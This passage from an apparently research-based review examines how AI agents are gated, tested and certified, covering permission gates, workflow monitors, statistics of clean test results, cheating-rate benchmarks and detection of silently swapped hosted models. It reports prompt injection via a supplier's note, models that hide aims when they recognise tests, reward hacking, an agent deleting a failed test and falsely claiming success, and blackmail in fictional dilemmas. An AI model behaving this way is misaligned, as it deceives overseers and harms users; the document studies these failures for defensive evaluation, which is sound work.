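This is strong evidence that a correctly written rule can stop a forbidden payment by any of these models, but weaker evidence about fraud in general. At the strictest of the three levels, 809 of the 1,293 attacks led all fourteen models to request a payment to the approved recipient. The policy permitted those payments, and Uchibeke does not judge whether they were legitimate.

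### Harm in advice and text

If a patient asks an agent whether to stop taking a blood thinner and the agent wrongly says yes, the gate has nothing to check because the agent made no tool call. Duddu and colleagues suggest that, for chatbots, a judge could replace the manifest and assess each prompt and answer. In their own results, however, the judge missed almost a fifth of one agent's unlawful disclosures. The hospital would need evidence of the judge's accuracy, which brings back the problem of certifying a model.

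Text can also do harm after a permitted action. In the earlier hospital example, the gateway sent a patient's record to a model to summarise. A gate could confirm that the model had the right record and sent the summary to the right doctor, but not that the summary included the patient's penicillin allergy. Some designs exclude such harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out a forbidden action, so unsafe text alone does not count.

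Salfeld-Nebgen could reply that the gate should control the prescription that follows. If the doctor relied on the summary and prescribed penicillin, a service that read the original record could still catch the allergy. This works only when the harmful text leads to an action that passes through a gate, so it would not protect the patient who stops taking a drug at home.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

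Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that reconciles a company's invoices. The user tells it to send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so a gate that checks only this request would allow it.

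Their solution is a monitor that records which files the agent used to make each new file. The monitor can then trace report.csv back to the raw invoices and compare it with the user's instruction. In 120 attacks on an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, the number of forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6. The number of legitimate tasks completed also fell slightly, from 104 to 100 out of 120. *ToolGuardian* (2026) and *Bounded Agents* (2026) also consider earlier actions when judging a new one. ToolGuardian, for example, can refuse a network connection after an agent has read sensitive data, even if the policy permits each step separately.

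Human review is a less reliable remedy. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject agents' requests. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55 percent of the unsafe requests, while those who saw the relevant history and its combined effect accepted 24 percent.

Even a full history of one task can be insufficient. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the assistant offers one time when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and a different time when the same slot is a confidential job interview. Either offer is harmless alone, but together they show that the assistant's choice depends on private information. Pandey and colleagues express the rule as a condition on any two runs, *t* and *t′*:

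if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t′*)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*))

Here "low" is the task and other ordinary inputs, and "hi" is the private information. D selects the part of the private information the assistant may use, in this case whether each slot is free. The last term, α(obs), is what the assistant discloses. If everything the assistant may use is the same in two runs, it must disclose the same thing in both.

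A single run cannot break this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never blocks a compliant run therefore cannot detect any violation, however capable it is.

Pandey and colleagues illustrated the result with nine language models as judges. When the models saw one action at a time, eight approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth blocked a step in three trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless comparison. When the models saw both runs together, eight caught the violation every time and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17 trials.

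A gate can therefore compare runs or accept some false alarms, or an auditor can look for the pattern later. Pandey and colleagues also suggest preventing the leak by giving the assistant only the free and busy times. The assistant then could not reveal the reasons, but it also could not use them for legitimate purposes.

### Trust in the policy and the evidence

A gate enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) assumes that the permission an agent receives already reflects what the user wants. *Sapien* (2026) has a language model write a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. It does this before the agent starts work, which limits the influence of hostile content, but the user still has to trust a model to write the right rules.

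This approach also depends on trusting the services that supply evidence, since a security scanner can sign a clean report after missing a serious flaw. He and Yu acknowledge that an authorised source could sign false evidence and that validators built on different models could share blind spots. A hospital using Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme would need its own list of trusted services, and it might want certified test results for the drug-interaction service.

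The gate must also check who sent the request. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), a policy that checks only the action misses attackers who impersonate authorised users. Its remedy is to authenticate the human sender of every message, so the gate depends on an operator or user claim even when it does not check the model.

All of these checks work only if the agent goes through the gate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), notes that checks across several calls work only when the monitor observes those calls. He and Yu's guarantee likewise assumes that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker. If an agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and the database still accepts it, the agent can change the database without a certificate.

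## The case that tests cannot certify behaviour, and what they do show

A gate that checks each action can stop a forbidden payment, but it cannot catch bad advice or a summary that omits an allergy. To guard against those, a hospital has to rely on how the model behaved in tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that test results cannot support the most serious claims that regulators want verified. Kaur (2026) is less sceptical, and calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean test result can be good evidence about common failures but is very weak evidence about rare ones.

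### The audit gap

Suppose two models refuse every dangerous request in a test, but only one has a hidden aim, which it conceals whenever it detects a test. Their answers could be identical, so an evaluator who sees only the answers cannot tell the models apart. Adding more prompts does not help if the model with the hidden aim recognises those as tests too.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument is based on this problem. They accept that tests can show a model has a capability, and can measure bias or robustness to specified inputs. They object to using tests as proof that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive.

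They use "audit gap" for the difference between the access to a model that a rule presupposes and the access that independent evaluators actually have. They measure access on a five-level scale from earlier research:

1. **Behavioural:** the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs.
2. **Outside-the-box:** the evaluator also reads the developer's documentation.
3. **Grey-box:** the evaluator sees some of the model's internals, such as its activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer.
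4. **White-box:** the evaluator has the weights, the training data and access to the training process.
5. **State-embedded:** a government uses its legal powers to inspect the model.

Seth and Sankarapu applied the scale to 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. For each one, they noted what developers must do, what would have to be true of the model for the requirement to mean anything, and what evidence regulators accept. They also rated whether independent evaluators could check the underlying claim. Green meant they could do so routinely, amber meant they could do so partly or with better access, and red meant they lack the necessary access.

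Three of the 21 were rated red and 16 amber. Singapore's AI Verify received the best rating, between green and amber, because it mostly tests specific properties such as bias. A United Nations resolution received no rating. California's SB-53, one of the three rated red, requires developers to report on catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such a report means little unless the developer can rule out early signs of a loss of control.

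The ratings are weaker than the argument behind them. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. They also depart from their own definition when they rate the NIST risk framework amber. By their account, the evidence accepted under the framework requires only behavioural access, which evaluators already have, so it should be green. They seem to have rated how far the evidence falls short of the claim. A defender of SB-53 could also reply that the law requires developers to disclose their assessments, not to prove that a danger is absent.

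Their second term, "fragile assurance", is more useful for writing a gate's rules. A safety claim is fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, a laboratory might run 10,000 prompts without a harmful answer and sign the statement "this model has no hidden objectives". That claim is fragile, but "this model gave no harmful answer to these 10,000 prompts" would not be, provided that others can repeat the test. A gate's signature check would accept either statement.

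### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence about what happens inside the model. They propose a voluntary trial in which an independent evaluator reproduces three results in a TEE:

- **A linear probe.** This is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and detects a concept, such as a request for help with a weapon. If it compares one example that contains the concept with one that does not, it should rank them correctly at least 95 percent of the time.
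- **Activation patching.** The developer replaces some activations with those from a different input, to find the components that cause the model to refuse. Disabling those components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- **A comparison before and after training.** This should show that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent body would set the minimum scores, and the evaluator would publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up. Seth and Sankarapu would like developers to be able to give European regulators a machine-readable certificate by 2028. It would contain the probe's score, the patching result and a hash identifying the TEE, and a gate could read these numbers as easily as a test score.

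Seth and Sankarapu cite one experiment in which probes detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But researchers train probes on examples of deception they already have, and a developer could train a model to pass them. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge the second risk and hope that requiring three kinds of evidence will make cheating harder.

The trial would also leave out the claim that motivated it, that the model has no hidden objectives. Each claim must take the form "the model reliably does this in that context", so that an evaluator can check it on new examples. A claim that the model refuses to help with bioweapons fits this form. The trial would therefore begin by strengthening claims that ordinary tests already partly support.

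Model size is another limit. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and simpler patching are feasible in a TEE for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure is not yet feasible for models above 405 billion. In speed tests, Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model in a TEE with little slowdown, which suggests that this limit is already easing.

### How much a clean result is worth

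Kaur asks how strongly *n* harmless answers in a row from a model favour a low harm rate over a high one. The calculation compares an elevated risk, where the model responds harmfully to a share *p*u of prompts, with an acceptable risk, where that share is a smaller value, *p*s.

A model with harm rate *p* answers one prompt harmlessly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dividing the probability for the elevated rate by the probability for the acceptable rate gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

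Λ = [(1 − *p*u) / (1 − *p*s)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds of elevated risk before the test by Λ gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. In the main examples, Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one.

Suppose the elevated rate is 1 percent and the acceptable rate 0.5 percent. Each harmless answer multiplies the odds that the rate is elevated by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so 138 harmless answers halve those odds. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would then put the chance of the elevated rate at one in three.

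Another standard limits false certification, the chance that a model with the elevated rate produces a clean result by luck. At a 1 percent harm rate, this chance is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 299 prompts. A model that passes can still have more than a 5 percent chance of being unsafe. After 299 clean prompts, Λ is 0.22, so someone who started from even odds should put the chance of elevated risk at about 18 percent.

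Detecting rarer failures requires much larger tests. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.1 percent and the acceptable rate is 0.05 percent, a clean result on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. That lowers the chance of elevated risk from 50 percent to 44 percent, so the result is almost no evidence. A model with the elevated rate would pass such a test 59 percent of the time.

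| Clean prompts needed to… | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is safe, Kaur's rule requires the last row.

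For rare harms, the number of prompts needed is approximately

*n* ≈ −ln τ / [*p*u(1 − *r*)]

where τ is the likelihood ratio the evaluator wants to reach and *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible test. With τ and *r* both at 0.5, the boundary lies at an elevated rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, even a perfect result on all 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds.

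The boundary depends on these choices. A test ten times larger would lower it tenfold. If the acceptable rate were near zero instead of half the elevated rate, the boundary would fall only to about 7 in a million.

These numbers show that Seth and Sankarapu are right about rare catastrophes. A test of this size cannot rule out a one-in-a-million failure, even in a model that hides nothing. Kaur does not claim that a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, is that rare, because its true rate is largely unknown. Still, a few hundred prompts without a failure are substantial evidence against a 1 percent failure rate, so dismissing all safety tests goes too far.

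Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is expected, because in 520 prompts a model with a 1 percent harm rate would fail about five times and one with a 0.5 percent rate two or three times. A single failure therefore favours the lower rate, but less strongly than no failures would.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an expert's attack campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds of elevated risk fall to a ninth of what they were. At a 0.1 percent harm rate, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Kaur chose these success rates as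 illustrations. To measure an actual success rate against unsafe models, an evaluator would have to try the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, which few laboratories report doing.

### When the prompts are not independent

The formula assumes that each prompt is an independent trial, but test writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between the model's answers to them. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. At a 1 percent harm rate, that is still enough to halve the odds but no longer to keep false certification below 5 percent.

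A certificate also has to state what the evaluator counted. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic tried 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four prompts that produced a harmful response. A reader can use these figures to estimate the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

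The prompts must also resemble the requests the model will get. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The average textual similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the tests and 0.057 between test prompts and real queries. The tests may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur had no data to check this. If a model fails only on a type of request that the test leaves out, a clean result puts no limit on how often it will fail in use.

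### What a 1 percent limit allows

Suppose a hospital's gate admits a model because a certificate puts its failure rate below 1 percent. If the model handles 100,000 requests a day, it could fail almost 1,000 times a day and still be within the certified rate.

If a model has no failures on 520 independent prompts, the limit is tighter, with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57 percent, or 570 failures a day. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure would only lower the limit to about three failures a day. The hospital could probably tolerate three clumsy appointment letters a day, but not three lethal drug doses. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to consider the number of requests and the harm each failure could cause, as well as the failure rate.

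### Models that recognise a test

The calculation so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader, so they must already suspect that something is grading them. Seth and Sankarapu also cite an experiment on blackmail and other harmful actions in which models distinguished tests from real use.

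Suppose a model responds harmfully to 1 percent of prompts but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 percent of test prompts. Its measured rate of harmful responses would be 0.1 percent. It would pass the 299-prompt test 74 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent if it recognised none of the prompts. If it recognised every prompt, it would always pass, so a clean result would not help rule out such a model. Kaur adds that if a model adopts one policy for the whole test, testers may learn little more than that policy from thousands of prompts.

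Records of real use avoid this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions. One agent deleted a software test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Such records can improve a certificate, but only after people have been exposed to the agent's mistakes.

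An artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. If a scenario reads like the start of a thriller, the model may continue the story instead of acting as it would in real use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this partly explains why Anthropic's Claude models chose blackmail in some fictional dilemmas.

### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues used those dilemmas to study how training affects test scores. In each one, an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22 percent of the time across three kinds of scenario. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different material.

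| Additional training | Amount (tokens) | Unethical choices on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the agent behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in the test nearly eliminated its bad behaviour on the test, but did not reduce its misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Another model, trained to give advice, reached about the same test score and did best in a broader audit. A certificate containing only the test score would make the two models look the same.

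Keeping the questions secret from the developer, as the double-blind test of Gemini did, would not solve this, because a developer can write its own cases with a similar structure. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of them. An issuer could ask whether the developer had trained on such cases, or add a second test that looks quite different from the first.

A record of the training would not certify a model's behaviour either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, the stage meant to instil good behaviour. The models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

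Claude Opus 4.5 made no unethical choices on the original dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that other scenarios could still provoke harmful behaviour that their tests do not detect.

### A router with a 5 percent threshold

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has the kind of score that a router could use. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan had tested 20 models by early December, and it keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up shared storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using.

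Suppose a company's router accepts only agents that cheat in less than 5 percent of runs. It would treat nine of the models as follows.

| Model | Cheating rate | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Admit |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Admit |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Admit |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Admit |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Refuse |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Refuse |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Refuse |
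| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Refuse |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Refuse |

The gap of 47 percentage points between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be chance, so it is a good reason to route similar tasks to Claude Opus 5.5. There is much less reason to treat 5 percent as a sharp line. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate on such tasks could be above the threshold. A stricter router could require the upper end of the interval to be below 5 percent, much as Saparning does for safety-critical systems, and would then reject this model. Gray Swan could narrow the interval only so far by repeating the same 25 scenarios, because repeated runs are not independent, so it would need new scenarios to narrow it further.

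Even a rate below the threshold may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At 4.1 percent, an agent with 100 chances would cheat about four times.

The same threshold can also have a different effect on another test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, a test developed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That rate was 11 percent, so a 5 percent threshold would have excluded every model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks on models as its examples, but its principle applies generally. Rates are comparable only if they describe the same kind of event under comparable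 conditions and each test measures that event accurately. A router's rule therefore has to specify the test as well as the threshold.

A low cheating rate is also weak evidence about other failures. The tracker includes a test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent against Gemini 4 Carbon. Faisal puts Google's Gemini 4 models among the strongest on this test, although they cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs on the cheating test. A company that wants an agent to read email from strangers might therefore do better with a model that the company's cheating threshold excludes.

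Measurement errors can also put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations. Because that monitor can miss cases, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, but a router that enforces a maximum rate needs an upper bound. Scoring software can be wrong too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that their program could read only 44 percent of one model's answers to a truthfulness test and marked the rest incorrect. A TEE running that program would have signed the wrong score.

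Finally, a rate measured on agents working alone may not apply to a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A router that assigns a job to several agents at once would need a rate measured on teams, even if every agent scored very well alone.

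## Whether the certificate still describes the system that answers

A test score applies only to the system that was tested. Customers usually reach a hosted model through a name such as GPT-4o, and the provider may have changed the system behind that name since the test.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give precise terms for this problem. An identifier, *i*, is the name or address that people use. A configuration, *s*, is everything behind it that could affect the behaviour under test. A resolution, *r*, is the route from the identifier to a configuration, as when a provider's servers send a request for "GPT-4o" to a particular model. A context, *C*, is the range of times, users and places over which someone wants to rely on a claim. The resolution is stable over that context if

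r(i; c) = s for every observation c in C

A claim is bound if its identifier is stable, meaning that it leads everyone to the same configuration throughout. Otherwise the claim is unbound.

A claim can be true even if nothing binds it to the exact model that was tested. Suppose a laboratory reports that 94 percent of model A's summaries contained no important error. The claim is false if the doctors who marked the summaries overlooked mistakes. If they marked correctly but the vendor replaced the model a week later under the same name, the claim is still true of the old model, but a customer who knows only the name cannot tell whether it applies to the new one. A second laboratory that gets 85 percent cannot tell whether the first was wrong, the two used different methods, or the model changed.

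Git, a system for storing versions of software, solves a similar problem by identifying each saved version with a hash of its contents, so a hash always refers to the same files. Git also has branch names, which refer to whatever version is newest. Hosted model names mostly work like branch names, so the same name can later refer to a different model.

### What can change behind a name

The table lists parts of a hosted system that a provider can change without changing its name. The recorded examples come from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The examples for retrieval and inference settings are illustrations.

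| Part | Example of a change or difference | Does the weight hash change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | DeepSeek moved the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months | Yes |
| System prompt (the provider's standing instructions) | Altered prompts caused three incidents with Grok on X in 2025 | No |
| Retrieval (documents the system looks up) | A hospital updates its drug database | No |
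| Filters | Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not have | No |
| Inference settings | A host makes the choice of words more random | No |
| Serving software | Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak | No |

The best-documented case involves two of these parts, the model and the system prompt. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout, although it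 referred to at least three configurations in less than a week.

OpenAI did not announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. A certificate for "GPT-4o" dated 23 April could have been accurate when issued and still have misled a customer on 26 April.

Retesting the model after the update might not have helped. OpenAI reports that its tests of the update generally looked good, and that none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI released it. A new certificate bound to the updated weights would have shown good scores for a model that OpenAI withdrew days later.

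### The system_fingerprint study

OpenAI has offered developers one way to notice such changes, a field called system_fingerprint in responses from its older programming interface. OpenAI describes the field as identifying the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each of six model names. They used the same prompt, account and settings for every request, so that only the time varied on their side.

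| Model name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Requests to each of the four dated model names returned dozens of different values, although a dated name is supposed to fix the version. A gate that accepted only the most common value for each name would have refused 81 percent of responses from the most consistent model and 93 percent from gpt-4.1.

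The study counts changes in a label, which can change without any change in behaviour. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field depends on. Two values might come from two data centres running the same model, and Ristea and Mavroudis do not report whether the answers differed. The values do seem to carry some information about the model. OpenAI was routing requests for gpt-4o to the August 2024 version, and those two names shared 121 values, while the May and November versions shared none with any other name. But OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface, so it has little future as a check.

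Published test reports rarely let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one that was tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that makes this possible, although all nine give their models versioned names and seven publish numerical safety results. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives scores for "gpt-5-main" but not the dated version that produced them. Anthropic came closest. It stated that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal versions. Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documents, and providers may keep better records internally.

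Binding a certificate to a specific version of a system is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can check it later.

### Attestation and outside fingerprinting

Ristea and Mavroudis compare two remedies. A provider can attest to its configuration from inside a TEE, as in the Attestable Audits design, which ties each answer to an audited model. Or an outsider can send the model a set of prompts, store a statistical summary of the answers as a behavioural fingerprint, and repeat the test later to compare the results.

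| | Attestation by the provider | Fingerprinting from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | The provider cooperates and sets up the TEE honestly, and the hardware is sound | The tester can send requests and has a reference to compare with |
| Detects | Any change to a part that the attestation covers | Changes that affect the answers to the chosen prompts |
| Misses | Changes to parts that the attestation leaves out | Changes that show only on other prompts, and deliberate concealment |
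| Result | An exact match or mismatch | A probability, which more prompts can sharpen |

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that any configuration change produces a different attestation report. This holds only if the report covers every part of the configuration. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired in October, proposes a chain of signatures from the training data to each answer. Its sample records contain a hash of the weights but no field for the system prompt, retrieval, filters or tools. The weight hash would have been the same before and after OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt on the Sunday night.

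Fingerprinting is less reliable against a dishonest provider, which could recognise the test prompts and tune a new model to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts and keeping others secret. If the answers to the public prompts stay the same while the answers to the secret ones change, the provider may have tuned the model to the public prompts.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes an intermediate approach in which the provider commits to a record of the model's internal activity before it learns which parts a checker will ask to see. A provider serving a cheaper model could produce a convincing record by also running the claimed model, but this would remove nearly all the saving. It could instead train the cheaper model to imitate the record, which the design limits but does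 not eliminate.

### Detecting a substituted model

Model substitution is common in some parts of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 endpoints (one model as served by one company), 11 failed a fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of questions on a medical test correctly through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that a service that passes once may change afterwards.

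*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one interface. The study's classifier recognised 97 percent of GPT-5's answers from OpenAI's own service. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13 to 97 percent. Lin and colleagues also treat a change of system_fingerprint during a conversation as a sign of switching. That is weaker evidence, because Ristea and Mavroudis received many different values from OpenAI itself.

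A provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for this by running the claimed model on each answer and measuring how surprising it finds the text:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual outliers. The tester therefore finds the temperature (the setting for randomness) that best centres the batch's scores, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The endpoint fails if that count exceeds a limit calibrated on a range of honest configurations.

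When a provider swapped 10 percent of its answers, the method caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in fees. None of the 26 ordinary honest endpoints failed more than 6.9 percent of audits. However, the tester needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out most closed models.

In one setting, Mei and colleagues also found that the method caught the previous release of the same model at most 7 percent of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. This is a serious weakness for checking certificates, because another release of the same model is a likely substitute when the name stays the same.

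*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's choice of tools as the fingerprint. The test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which it picks. With 20 such tasks and 50 samples of each, it distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested. When honest providers added their own system prompts, it wrongly reported a substitution 7 percent of the time, compared with 67 and 53 percent for two tests based on text.

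That tolerance is useful if a certificate covers only the model. If it also covers the system prompt, the tester needs a method that detects changes to the prompt. One provider openly adds its own prompt, and Mei and colleagues' method flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent of audits with long ones.

Other methods are designed to detect any change. Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts to which two first words are almost equally likely, since a tiny change in the model tends to make one more likely than the other. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes appears in the public log of the host, Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint a year, but they found no suitable prompts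 on about a fifth of the endpoints they tried. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it works only where the provider reveals the model's word probabilities, as 23 percent of reachable endpoints on one large gateway did.

An alarm this sensitive tells a hospital that something has changed, but not whether the summaries are now worse.

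### What the certificate should name

Suppose model A's vendor changes some part of the system every week. If the certificate names the exact configuration, it lapses with every change. Doctors had to mark 500 summaries for the first test, so testing weekly would mean marking 26,000 a year, or more than 2,000 hours of work at five minutes each. The vendor might also delay a security fix to avoid losing its certificate.

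A certificate that names only "model A" requires just one test a year, but from the second week onward it covers a system that nobody has tested. A certificate for a family of models may also cover models that nobody has tested in any version.

A hash of the weights can miss the effects of changing the serving software, though it looks like a reasonable compromise because the certificate would survive routine work on the servers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights on the same type of graphics chip, with the same prompts and settings, and changed only the serving software. The table gives the scores of a small DeepSeek model on a mathematics test, with an invented threshold of 75 percent.

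| Serving software | Score | Decision at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.5% | Admit |
| vLLM | 78.3% | Admit |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | Admit |
| SGLang | 78.2% | Admit |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | Refuse |
| Ollama | 61.9% | Refuse |

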